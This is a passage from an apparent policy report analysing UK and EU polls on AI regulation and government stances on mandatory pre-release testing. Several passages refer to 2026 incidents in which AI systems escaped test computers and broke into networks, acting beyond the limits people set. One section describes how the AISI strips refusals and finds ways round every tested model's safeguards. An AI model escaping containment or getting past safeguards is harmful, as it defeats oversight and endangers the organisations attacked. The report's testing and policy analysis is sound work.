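The liability figures also give a rough idea of how much the format matters. Both polls asked about liability in broadly similar terms, and support was 18 points lower in the second. If the change of format lowered support for government involvement in testing by the same amount, the 82% for AISI testing would become 64%, close to the actual 61% for stricter government regulation of testing. The match is partly luck, because the wording of both items changed and a tick-list doesn't lower every answer equally. In YouGov's drinks experiment, it lowered the figure for wine by ten points and the figure for water by six. But the comparison suggests that support for government involvement may not really have fallen.

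After the same adjustment, auditing is still about 22 points lower than expected. It also scored 19 points lower than government regulation in the same list, where both had the same format, so people did respond differently to auditing.

One possible reason is that respondents would rather have the government do the checking than a private firm. The phrase "independent third-party auditing before deployment" is also jargon, and some people may have skipped it because they didn't understand it. Others may have thought that stricter government regulation would include audits and seen no point in ticking both boxes.

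Some respondents may also have left auditing out for a more practical reason. YouGov asked how to prevent incidents like the break-ins, and an audit before deployment might have come too late to stop them. If Tern tested its chatbot in January on a computer accidentally left connected to the internet, the chatbot could get into a supplier's network before an auditor arrived in February to decide whether it was ready for its March launch. Respondents who thought this through might still have wanted an auditor to check every new model before the public could use it.

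In January, Tern needed a rule about how to run tests, requiring testers to keep the computer offline, watch what the model does, and report any escape. After a summer of accidents during tests, this is the most natural meaning of "testing practices." A duty to test before release is different, just as rules on how laboratories store viruses are different from a rule that drug companies must test their vaccines. A government could introduce either without the other. Requiring companies to do more tests without requiring more care might even lead to more break-ins.

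The 61% is therefore weak evidence of support for pre-release testing, though some respondents probably had such testing in mind. The word "stricter" is also confusing, because it implies that Britain already regulated these tests.

Even without adjusting for format, the two polls don't contradict each other. Between 61% and 100% of people in the August poll chose government regulation of testing, independent auditing or both, and the true figure could easily be above 82%. The 42% who picked one kind of outside check were choosing from a list of remedies for a particular problem, so the other 58% didn't necessarily oppose it.

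### Polls for charities and campaigners

In a poll on child safety, 78% of UK adults agreed that AI companies should be made to test for AI-related harms before they release products, almost as much support for compulsory testing as ControlAI had found. Savanta (2026) ran the poll for the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds images of child sexual abuse online and works to stop their spread. Savanta interviewed 2,204 adults online between 6 and 9 March 2026, four months before the first of the break-ins became public. The results appear in the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

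This statement is clear about pre-release testing, but it leaves the testing to the companies. Support for it and support for tests by the AISI are only four points apart, although people who distrust technology companies might be expected to be much less keen on company testing. Differences in survey firm and wording could easily produce a gap of that size. People seem to support mandatory testing whoever does it, so asking whether they support testing by one body reveals little about which tester they would choose.

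The Internet Watch Foundation gave more prominence to another result. It reported that 82% wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe by design and futureproofed from causing harm", an aim that is hard to disagree with. The charity applies this result to "uncensored" AI systems at the top of its press release, although its fuller description covers AI systems in general. The 78% result is more useful because it is about something companies would have to do.

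Online safety campaigners have asked for even more. In a YouGov poll for the Online Safety Act Network, 84% found it convincing that users would be safer if companies had to prove that their products were "designed and tested to be safe before use". The 5Rights Foundation's *New polling finds the public want platforms proven safe before use* compares this requirement to the standard for toys and food. The poll was mostly about online platforms such as social media, and this result is about whether people think the policy would work. Many who think so presumably support it too, but some might still find it too expensive or too slow.

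The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *UK public want social media platforms to be safe by design* reports, apparently from the same poll, that 75% think nobody should be able to use an AI chatbot until its design makes it fully safe.

Taken literally, this standard would remove every existing chatbot from the market, because none is fully safe. About half of Britons use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in October 2026. If both figures are right, at least a quarter of the public (75 + 50 − 100) uses AI weekly and also supports a standard that much of that AI would fail. They probably want companies to take much more care, rather than to have their chatbots banned. That is reasonable, but a government can't tell from it how strict its tests should be.

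### A choice between safety and the economy

In most of these questions, people could ask for safety without giving anything up. In December 2025, Diffusion and CPS Insights instead asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six subjects, including independent oversight of AI. YouGov collected the data, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, was a partner in the survey.

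Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* concludes that the British public "overwhelmingly favours more active regulation of AI", and that views are broadly similar across demographic groups. This is stronger evidence than another large majority on a question that only asks whether people support regulation, because respondents who cared most about jobs and growth could choose those instead. It is consistent with the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that only 38% would accept lighter rules to keep up with other countries.

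The survey had 2,911 respondents, according to Diffusion's *UK Compass*, and included extra interviews with groups that ordinary polls reach in small numbers. For example, it had 250 Black British respondents, somewhat more than NatCen's national survey did. A result near 50% for a group of 250 still has a margin of error of about six points.

The phrase "economic opportunity" is abstract, and respondents may not have thought they would personally lose any. An engineer whose employer might move abroad, or a patient waiting for an AI tool that reads scans, would face a harder choice. Diffusion also tested political messages in the same project and advises campaigners on which words win people over, which is a reason to look closely at how each choice was worded before treating a result as a settled preference.

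### Did the break-ins change people's minds?

British people were worried after the break-ins. In a Freshwater Strategy poll for the newspaper City AM, 85% of UK voters were concerned about AI systems acting beyond the limits that people set for them, including 43% who were very concerned. Only 13% were unconcerned, which leaves about 2% with no view, remarkably few for such a technical subject. Koopman's report on the poll appeared within weeks of the first news of the incidents. The poll shows that worry was high in August 2026, but a single poll can't show whether it had risen.

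YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September 2026, provides some evidence of a rise in concern. The break-ins may be only part of the explanation, because the article followed a week of public warnings about the dangers of AI. Concern about several uses of AI had also been growing long before then, according to the two national surveys of 2022 and 2024.

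About three in five Britons had a negative view of AI companies, Hale (2026) reported in October in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. But people thought far worse of tobacco and gambling firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*. Dislike of AI companies may make people more willing to have outsiders check them, but it is not the same as support for a testing law.

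There is no comparable evidence that support for testing rose. It was already high before the incidents. In 2023, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, found "widespread support for AI safety testing" in a survey of nine countries, including the UK. Support for some form of mandatory testing was 82% in both January and late 2025, and 78% in March 2026. The questions were worded too differently to treat these figures as a trend. YouGov's August poll isn't comparable either, because its tick-list would have produced lower figures even if nobody had changed their mind.

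Support for a related policy barely changed in an earlier period when AI was also advancing quickly. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) describes a YouGov survey from October 2023 in which 60% wanted public policy to prevent superintelligent AI from emerging. Fifteen months later, 60% supported a ban on AI that could become smarter than humans. The questions differed, so a small change could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one.

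If the break-ins did make people keener on testing, a question about whether they support it might not show the change, because most of those alarmed were probably in favour already. Support could rise from 82% to 90% only if almost half of the remaining 18% changed their minds. YouGov could more easily detect a change in how strongly people feel by asking whether they "strongly" or only "somewhat" support tests by the AISI, or how many months they would wait for a new model while the AISI tested it. A supporter who would have accepted a two-week wait before July 2026 might now accept six months, but a support question would count them the same way both times.

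## How the British government has treated mandatory testing

No British law makes the developer of a general-purpose AI model test it before release, or let anyone else test it. Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham have each led governments that paid for independent testing but left companies free to refuse it. Labour had promised a stricter approach before Starmer took office.

### Existing regulators and a new institute

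In March 2023, Sunak's government set out its AI policy in a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers decided against creating a new AI law or regulator. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles, including safety and fairness, to AI in their own fields. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) would oversee AI that uses personal data, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) would oversee medical software. The principles had no legal force. Ministers argued that rigid rules would hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed.

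This works reasonably well for AI with a single purpose. A tool that reads cancer scans is a medical device, and the MHRA already had rules for those. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to assign to one regulator. If Tern's chatbot leaked patients' names, the ICO could act, but no regulator had the job of checking before launch whether the chatbot would write code for attacking a hospital.

Sunak did set up a body to study such dangers, but it could not prevent a launch. In April 2023 the government put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models. That November, when Sunak hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AISI. In a speech the week before the summit, Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand.

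### Labour's promise

In February 2024, when Labour was in opposition, its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, told the BBC programme *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that a Labour government would replace voluntary testing with a legal duty. The Guardian reported that companies would have to tell the government when they planned to build AI above a certain level of capability, test it under independent oversight and share the results with officials. The plan was close to the compulsory AISI testing that 82% of people supported in ControlAI's poll a year later.

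The party's manifesto for the July 2024 election was vaguer. It promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but didn't mention testing. In its first King's Speech, the annual list of planned laws, the new government said it would look for suitable AI legislation, but it didn't list an AI bill. Kyle, by then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference in November 2024 that a bill would follow in 2025. He said it would make companies' voluntary commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

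Two months later Starmer announced a plan to spread AI through the economy, and said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". Testing first is sensible, because testers who have spent a year trying to break a model should know better than anyone what a law ought to require. But Starmer didn't say by what date, or after what finding, Britain would understand AI well enough to regulate it, and with new models arriving every few months, a government can always say that it needs to learn more.

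The promised bill did not appear in 2025. Liz Kendall, who replaced Kyle that September, told MPs in early December that she did not plan an all-encompassing AI bill and preferred to deal with particular problems. The manifesto had promised rules for only a handful of companies, so her answer left it unclear whether the government still planned to introduce them.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced bills in 2023 and 2025 to create an AI authority. Neither had government backing, and neither became law.

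### Calls for a law in autumn 2026

Pressure for a law grew after the break-ins of summer 2026. By early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, which *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) calls a "kill switch". Neither power would by itself let ministers make companies test their systems.

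In the same month the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill. It was concerned about discrimination, privacy and whether people harmed by AI can get a remedy, so its proposals cover the most powerful models as well as everyday systems that help decide who gets housing or welfare. The government was due to reply by 14 November but had not done so by 17 November.

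A government spokesperson accepted that the current patchwork of laws, covering areas such as data protection, product safety and online safety, might not always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that wanted to lead the world on AI rules but was struggling to agree how far they should go.

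In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary" but did not announce a testing law. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes him telling developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." A regulator under an approval system would tell developers much the same, but a developer that ignored Narayan would face no penalty.

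On the same day, Narayan told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. He said the government would consider adding protections against AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water.

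### A testing power in the cyber bill

The government proposed its addition to the cyber bill a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the addition as a way for officials to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and more detailed regulations to follow.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much wider power, under which the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to test their own models and punish those that refused. Smith opposes the clause, particularly because ministers introduced it so late that Parliament had little chance to examine it. Her account and Telecompaper's may well describe the same clause, since as an opponent she has a reason to stress how far the power could extend, and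 Telecompaper's summary is close to the government's own presentation.

Even on Smith's reading, the bill would not create a general duty to test before release. A developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. A developer could therefore launch a chatbot in March without any test, and officials could order it to test the chatbot if an electricity network built its control room around it in June.

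The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). On 30 November the government was still promising to pass the bill.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham set out his own approach on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He read out part of a letter he had just received from the directors of the AISI, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In that passage, the directors said AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they said they were highly uncertain (transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne, 2026). They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody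 has reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Burnham's answer was an international agreement. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles for it:

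- people can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The third principle comes closest to independent testing. Burnham told the MPs that the experts might work inside AI companies, which isn't on his office's list. That could matter a lot, because an expert inside Tern might notice the hospital code while engineers were still training the model, whereas an outside tester might get the finished chatbot only a few weeks before launch. But the principle doesn't specify whether the checks must come before release or what should happen if the experts find something dangerous, so a country could sign up to it and still let Tern launch the chatbot over the experts' objections.

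Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. His office says the Budget provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but does not say how much of this is for testing. Burnham offered the companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, and they can decline.

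Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported two days later that ministers wanted international agreement before any dedicated AI law at home. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said on *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Kyle had promised compulsory testing on the same programme less than three years earlier. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reports that Reynolds thought a legal duty would be counter-productive. As of 7 December 2026, the government had introduced no bill to create such a duty.

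### How the AISI tests a model

The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan, and the developer decides what they can see. The most basic access lets testers send the model questions and read its answers, as a paying customer can. Some developers provide much more. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described giving the institute special versions of their systems and information about how their safeguards worked.

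Suppose Tern has trained its chatbot to refuse requests for attack code. If testers have only the ordinary version and it refuses every request, they can't tell whether it is able to write the code. With a version that doesn't refuse, they can find out. They can then try to get past the ordinary version's refusals, which shows how much protection those refusals offer. If two models are equally able to write the code, one whose refusals hold up against every attempt is safer than one whose refusals fail after ten minutes.

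The institute described several kinds of test in an early account of its methods. Staff can automatically put large sets of questions to a model, for example on chemistry or biology. Specialists can spend days trying to make it misbehave. Testers can also give it a long task to do alone, or compare what people can do with and without its help. The subjects include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and whether a model could escape human control.

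In some tests, the model has to break into a simulated company network. Constantin reports that two OpenAI models beat the institute's hardest test of this kind in five hours. According to the institute's December 2026 report, the models' safeguards were switched off and nobody was defending the network. The result therefore shows what the models could do to an undefended network, rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

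Testing can lead to improvements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has found dozens of weaknesses through tests before release. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had redesigned part of its safeguards because the institute had discovered a method for getting past them on many subjects.

The public sees only some of the results. In May 2024 the institute reported that five chatbots were all easy to manipulate, but it identified them only by colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers could not tell who had made them. It has been more open about some models, including a version of Claude in November 2024 and the two OpenAI models in 2026. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pooled results from more than 30 models, often without naming them. The testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, though this took more than seven hours for one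 newer system, compared with ten minutes for an older one.

Secrecy has a practical purpose, because a detailed account of how to get past a safeguard could help criminals until the company fixes it. But it also usually prevents people choosing a chatbot from looking up how it did in testing. The institute has never certified models as safe. When it was founded, the government said the available methods were probably not good enough to justify doing so, and the directors' 2026 letter suggests they still aren't.

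### If a company refuses

If a company refuses to let the institute test a model before release, the institute has no legal power to compel it. Its staff can ask again, and ministers can complain in public. Testers can buy access once the model is on sale, but by then it is also available to criminals.

Politico reported in April 2024, nearly six months after the Bletchley summit, that several leading companies had still not let the institute test their models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Companies cooperated a good deal more after that, although no law required them to.

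In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute. Narayan says Britain kept its access by negotiating with the companies and the US government, including at the United Nations in New York and at a meeting the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

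Supporters of the present system can say that diplomacy restored access in 17 days, faster than any court would have. Supporters of a law can reply that Britain would have had no other way to regain access if the talks had failed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute's work, conclude that it can't take early access for granted and suggest that it build up other roles, such as helping private firms to test AI.

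### Would a testing law cost Britain the newest models?

Ministers and their critics both want outsiders to test AI, but they disagree about what would happen if Britain forced a company to take part.

Reynolds worries most about what would happen if Britain took a legal step and, "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". Companies in the United States and China build nearly all the most advanced models, and they could decide not to sell them in Britain. He thinks having rules but no companies to regulate is as bad as having plenty of companies and no rules.

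Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who questioned Burnham about AI at the Liaison Committee, disagrees. He argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever a company builds it.

Suppose Tern expects sales of £1 billion a year from its new chatbot, including £40 million in Britain, and a British testing law would make it wait six weeks. If Tern launched on time everywhere else and six weeks late in Britain, it would lose about £4.6 million in sales (40 × 6/52). Leaving Britain altogether would lose it £40 million a year. On these figures, Tern would accept the test and launch late in Britain.

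Leaving Britain would make financial sense for Tern if the test delayed its launch everywhere, because six weeks of worldwide sales are worth about £115 million, far more than the British market. Tern might also leave if it feared that testers would leak its secrets, or if the US government objected. Reynolds's warning is therefore more convincing for a law that delays a global launch, or that the US government opposes, than for one that only delays sales in Britain.

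Smith cites figures from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, which has a general AI law. Britain had no testing law, so something else must have caused its 7%. If a British law had an effect as large as the whole gap between Britain and the EU, companies would delay or withhold about four more releases in every hundred.

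That is a modest drawback, but the estimate may be too low. The EU is a much bigger market than the UK, so companies have more reason to put up with its rules. The percentage also gives minor updates the same weight as the major new models that Reynolds is worried about. Smith points out that AI is becoming essential for finding weaknesses in computer systems before attackers do, so even a short delay could leave British hospitals and companies less protected than American ones.

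The Ada Lovelace Institute's late-2025 poll had no question about waiting for a product already available in other countries, or never getting it, so it doesn't show whether the public would accept either.

### Can one country's law reduce the danger?

Reynolds also has an argument that applies even if no companies leave. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away. If Tern launches its chatbot in America while it waits for a British test, a criminal in another country can use it to attack a British hospital the same day. Narayan made a similar point in his speech, saying that openly distributed models make it impossible for a country to be an island.

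This is a good reason to seek an international agreement, but a weaker reason to do nothing in the meantime. The law would still protect British users from a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged self-harm, because they would be less likely to use it before it was tested. Testers might at least learn about threats from abroad early enough to warn hospitals. The law could also apply quite directly to Google DeepMind, a leading developer with its headquarters in London.

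Waiting for an agreement is also risky, because the Manchester Compact needs the consent of governments that compete with each other over AI. Reynolds himself described much of the race as a contest between the United States and China. If those two countries won't accept independent checks in 2027, Britain will have waited another year and will still have to decide whether to act alone.

### The institute's relations with Washington

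Officials also fear that the institute could lose early access to American AI tools if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. A testing law would require companies to give the institute access, but only once they wanted to sell in Britain. Today the institute can sometimes see a model well before its developer has decided where to sell it, and can learn things about the model's safeguards that a law is unlikely to list. Companies might give a regulator only what the law required.

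If the White House objected to the tests again, a British law might not make American companies comply, because their own government could do them more damage than Britain could.

The government could reduce the risk by leaving the institute as a research body and having a separate regulator punish companies that refuse a test. The institute's staff could then go on working with developers as they do now. Companies might still hold something back, knowing that a bad result could reach the regulator, but the testers would have no power to fine them.

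### Expertise, speed and investment

In his October speech, Narayan used an example from the Industrial Revolution to defend building up expertise as well as passing laws. He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with only four inspectors at first.

The example supports his critics at least as much as it supports him. The 1833 law gave those inspectors the right to enter factories and the power to enforce the rules inside. Few mill owners who employed young children would have let an inspector in if they could have refused. The earlier laws had failed for lack of inspectors. The AISI now has inspectors, but there is no law that gives them such powers.

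Narayan has a stronger argument about the need for skilled staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute has recruited leading specialists although it pays less than private companies. Such people can often choose where they work, and some might not want to collect evidence for fines. If a government passed a testing law without enough testers, models would have to wait for approval, or the tests would be too lenient to fail any of them.

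Starmer wanted to understand AI before regulating it, partly because legislation is slow. Parliament can take more than a year to pass a law, and a test written into it could be useless by the time it came into force. Parliament could instead require developers to give access for testing and let specialists update the tests as models change. The government seems to accept this approach for its cyber clause, since it plans to fill in the details later through regulations. The drawback, as Smith's complaint about the clause shows, is that ministers get wide powers before anyone knows how they will use them.

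The 2023 white paper and Starmer's 2025 plan were both based on the hope that light rules would attract investment from AI companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues instead that AI will not deliver its benefits unless the public trusts it. Labour's original promise would have avoided much of the conflict between attracting companies and earning public trust, because it covered only a handful of companies. A start-up making software for dentists, for example, would not have been affected.

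In early December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, also called for testing before release to become the norm, Constantin reports. Such a norm could be set by law, but Britain has so far relied on custom.

### What exists in law, by consent or not at all

The table covers the main measures in the British polls, as things stood on 7 December 2026.

| Measure | Position in Britain |
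|---|---|
| Legal liability for harm caused by AI | In law, through general rules such as negligence, with no special regime for AI |
| Power to stop a harmful AI product | In law for some products, through existing regulators |
| Testing by the developer before release | In law for some products, such as medical devices; otherwise by consent |
| Testing of advanced models by the AISI | By consent |
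| Independent auditing before deployment | By consent |
| Official access to developers' safety information | Mostly by consent |
| A single independent regulator for AI | Does not exist |
| The AISI as a regulator | Does not exist |
| Licences for developers of advanced AI | Do not exist |
| A general rule that AI must be proved safe before release | Does not exist |
| Bans on AI that could improve itself or become smarter than humans | Do not exist |

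In both Ada Lovelace Institute surveys, nearly nine in ten people wanted a power to stop harmful products, but UK regulators have it only for some kinds of harm. The MHRA can take an unsafe medical device off the market, and the ICO can order a company to stop misusing personal data. If Tern's chatbot gave users code for attacking a hospital but broke no rule on medicines, data or online safety, no regulator would have a clear power to take it offline.

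## Eurobarometer and other surveys in the European Union

The European Union, unlike Britain, has a general AI law, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. EU institutions run opinion surveys, known as Eurobarometer, in all 27 member states. In one from early 2026, 80% of respondents wanted careful regulation of AI development for the sake of safety, even if this constrained developers. This is strong evidence that few Europeans want AI companies to be unregulated, but much weaker evidence about support for testing, because people who want very different rules could have given the same answer. Some academic surveys provide more direct evidence because they included questions about who should police AI.

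### How Eurobarometer works

The European Commission ordered the Eurobarometer survey *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* and published the results in February 2025. The polling firm Verian interviewed 26,415 people aged 15 and over between 25 April and 22 May 2024, an average of 978 per country.

In most countries, Verian picks a random starting address in each selected area. The interviewer follows a set route from there, calls at addresses at regular intervals, and uses a computer to select which member of the household to question. If that person is out, the interviewer returns up to three times. Because people cannot volunteer, Eurobarometer avoids self-selection, the main weakness of opt-in panels. However, most interviews take place face to face in people's homes, and some people give an interviewer more socially acceptable answers than they would give online.

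For a country with 1,000 interviews, a result near 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Verian weights the countries by population to get the EU average, so Germany affects it far more than Malta does.

### What the 84% agreed with

In the 2024 survey, 84% of respondents agreed that "Robots and Artificial Intelligence are technologies that require careful management", including 51% who "totally" agreed. Another 12% disagreed.

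The statement doesn't mention work, although most of the survey was about it and people often quote the figure as if it were about AI at work. It also doesn't specify who should do the managing. Both a factory owner who trains staff to use a robot safely and a ministry that bans the robot would be managing it carefully. The word "careful" makes the statement hard to reject, since hardly anyone wants careless management.

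Just before this part of the interview, respondents had heard that robots include machines that help surgeons and automatic tills in supermarkets. Some of the 12% may have thought that a supermarket till does not need managing.

Official summaries made the result sound more specific than it was. According to the European Commission press release *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), 84% think AI needs careful management "to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace". The survey statement mentioned neither aim. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an analysis by the polling firm Verian, describes the same figure as overwhelming support for careful regulation. But someone who thinks companies should manage AI carefully without state involvement would also have agreed with the statement.

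A different question was clearly about rules. Interviewers asked how important each of five rules would be for digital technologies in the workplace, including AI:

| Rule | Very or somewhat important |
|---|---|
| Protecting workers' privacy | 82% |
| Involving workers and their representatives in the design and adoption of new technologies | 77% |
| More transparency when employers use technology to make personnel decisions | 75% |
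| Prohibiting fully automated decision-making | 74% |
| Limiting the automated monitoring of employees | 72% |

The fourth rule, a ban, was nearly as popular as the milder ones. Similarly, 78% disliked the idea of technology automatically firing workers. Many Europeans evidently want legal limits on what employers do with AI. But all five rules cover how employers use a system, so an employer could obey them all while choosing staff with a tool that nobody had checked for errors.

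None of the survey's eleven questions on digital technology and AI covered testing before release, outside auditors or a regulator's power to block a model.

### Differences between member states

Agreement that robots and AI need careful management was at least 80% in 22 of the 27 member states. These are the highest and lowest figures:

| Country | Agree |
|---|---|
| Finland | 97% |
| Sweden | 95% |
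| Denmark | 94% |
| Luxembourg | 94% |
| Netherlands | 94% |
| EU average | 84% |
| Portugal | 77% |
| Croatia | 76% |
| Romania | 67% |

The 30-point gap between Finland and Romania is far too large to be due to chance. It was only 17 points in 2017, but by 2024 agreement had risen by five points in Finland and fallen by eight in Romania. Across the EU as a whole, agreement fell by four points over the same period, despite the release of ChatGPT.

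Support for careful management of AI tended to be higher among groups with a more positive view of it. In Denmark, 84% thought robots and AI were a good thing for society, the highest share in the EU, compared with only 53% in Romania. Young people had a better opinion of AI than older people and were slightly more likely to want it carefully managed (87% of those aged 15 to 24, compared with 83% of those aged 55 and over). The Danes may welcome AI and still expect someone to inspect it, as most people do with cars.

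Romania's result is harder to explain. Romanians were also among the least likely to agree with several favourable statements, such as that AI is necessary because it can do boring jobs. If they distrusted AI, they should have been keener than others on managing it carefully. Perhaps many had little interest in the subject and didn't want to endorse any strong statement about it. Translation may matter too, because "careful management" could sound stricter in some languages than in others.

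Part of the difference may come from how Verian recruited its respondents. In Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands, it recruited people by telephone instead of sending an interviewer to the door. These are the only three countries where at least three-quarters of people "totally" agreed with the statement. People who agree to an interview over the telephone may be more interested in public affairs than those recruited at the door. But this can't be the main explanation, since overall agreement was just as high in Denmark and Luxembourg, where Verian recruited people in its usual way.

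### Where the 80% comes from

The 80% figure comes from a later Eurobarometer on the Digital Decade, the EU's programme of technology targets for 2030. Fieldwork took place in February and March 2026. The European Commission released the first results in the spring and the full survey on 17 June, according to its *2026 State of the Digital Decade report shows progress* (2026).

The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reproduces the survey's wording. Across the EU, 80% agreed with a statement that AI development "should be carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers had to accept "some constraints" as a result. Only 15% preferred a rival statement that called for "as few restrictions as possible", even at some risk to safety.

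The two shares add up to 95% for the EU and 98% for Belgium, where 80% wanted careful regulation and 18% wanted few restrictions. Respondents therefore probably had to choose between the statements, which would make this a trade-off question. People who tend to agree with everything can't agree with both statements if they can pick only one. That makes the 80% better evidence than the slightly higher 84% from the earlier survey.

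The European Commission shortened the wording as it reused it. Its early release, *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026), kept the point about constraints on developers. By June, its *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026) reported only that 80% of citizens "support careful regulation of Artificial Intelligence". This omits the most informative part of the result, which is that people chose regulation after hearing an argument against it.

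The other AI findings that the Commission and The Brussels Times reported from the 2026 survey cover topics such as privacy, deepfakes and support for European AI companies. None is about testing, auditors or blocking a model. This is less conclusive than the complete 2024 questionnaire, because the reports may not cover every question in the survey.

### What "carefully regulated" leaves open

People in the 2026 survey preferred careful regulation to minimal restrictions by more than five to one. The ratio would still be four to one if everyone who chose neither statement had preferred minimal restrictions, so a politician who wants to scrap most of the EU's AI rules can't claim public support.

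It is much harder to say what rules the 80% want. Tern's chatbot, which can write code for attacking a hospital, could face any of five kinds of check, from tests by the company to approval by a regulator, and all five would put some safety constraints on Tern. One respondent may think two weeks of tests by Tern's own engineers would be careful enough, while another may want a regulator to spend six months on it, and both would be part of the 80%.

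The rival statement may also have led people with moderate views to choose the majority option. Someone who wants only labels on AI-generated images would probably have chosen careful regulation as closer to their view than "as few restrictions as possible".

The drawback in the question was mild for most respondents, because "some constraints" sounds minor and would fall on developers, and few people develop AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute at least warned respondents to its British poll that waiting for proof of safety might slow things down. A European version could have mentioned new AI tools arriving six months later than in the United States. It might still have produced a large majority, but respondents would have been considering a drawback that affected them.

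Because the EU already has the AI Act, its surveys raise a further difficulty that doesn't arise in Britain. People who agree that AI should be carefully regulated may think the present law is about right or far too weak. In 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Both supporters and opponents of the delay could have agreed with the Eurobarometer statement, since supporters can argue that careful regulation takes time to prepare.

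### An independent authority

A group of European and South Korean researchers asked 24,493 people in 11 countries whether they supported a new independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Seven of the countries are in the EU: Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports majority support in every country, ranging from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

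The article dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024 to 2025 in another. Both dates are well before the break-ins of summer 2026, so the majorities weren't a reaction to them.

This is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring support for an independent regulator in the EU. But "monitor and regulate" could describe an authority that inspects chatbots after launch and fines their makers, or one that has to approve every model before launch.

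The Italian result suggests that naming an institution can lower support. In the 2024 Eurobarometer, 19% of Italians disagreed that robots and AI need careful management, so as many as 81% may have agreed. Only about 60% wanted an independent authority, though that figure comes from a different question and sample. ControlAI's British poll had a similar gap between support for requiring proof of safety and support for licensing.

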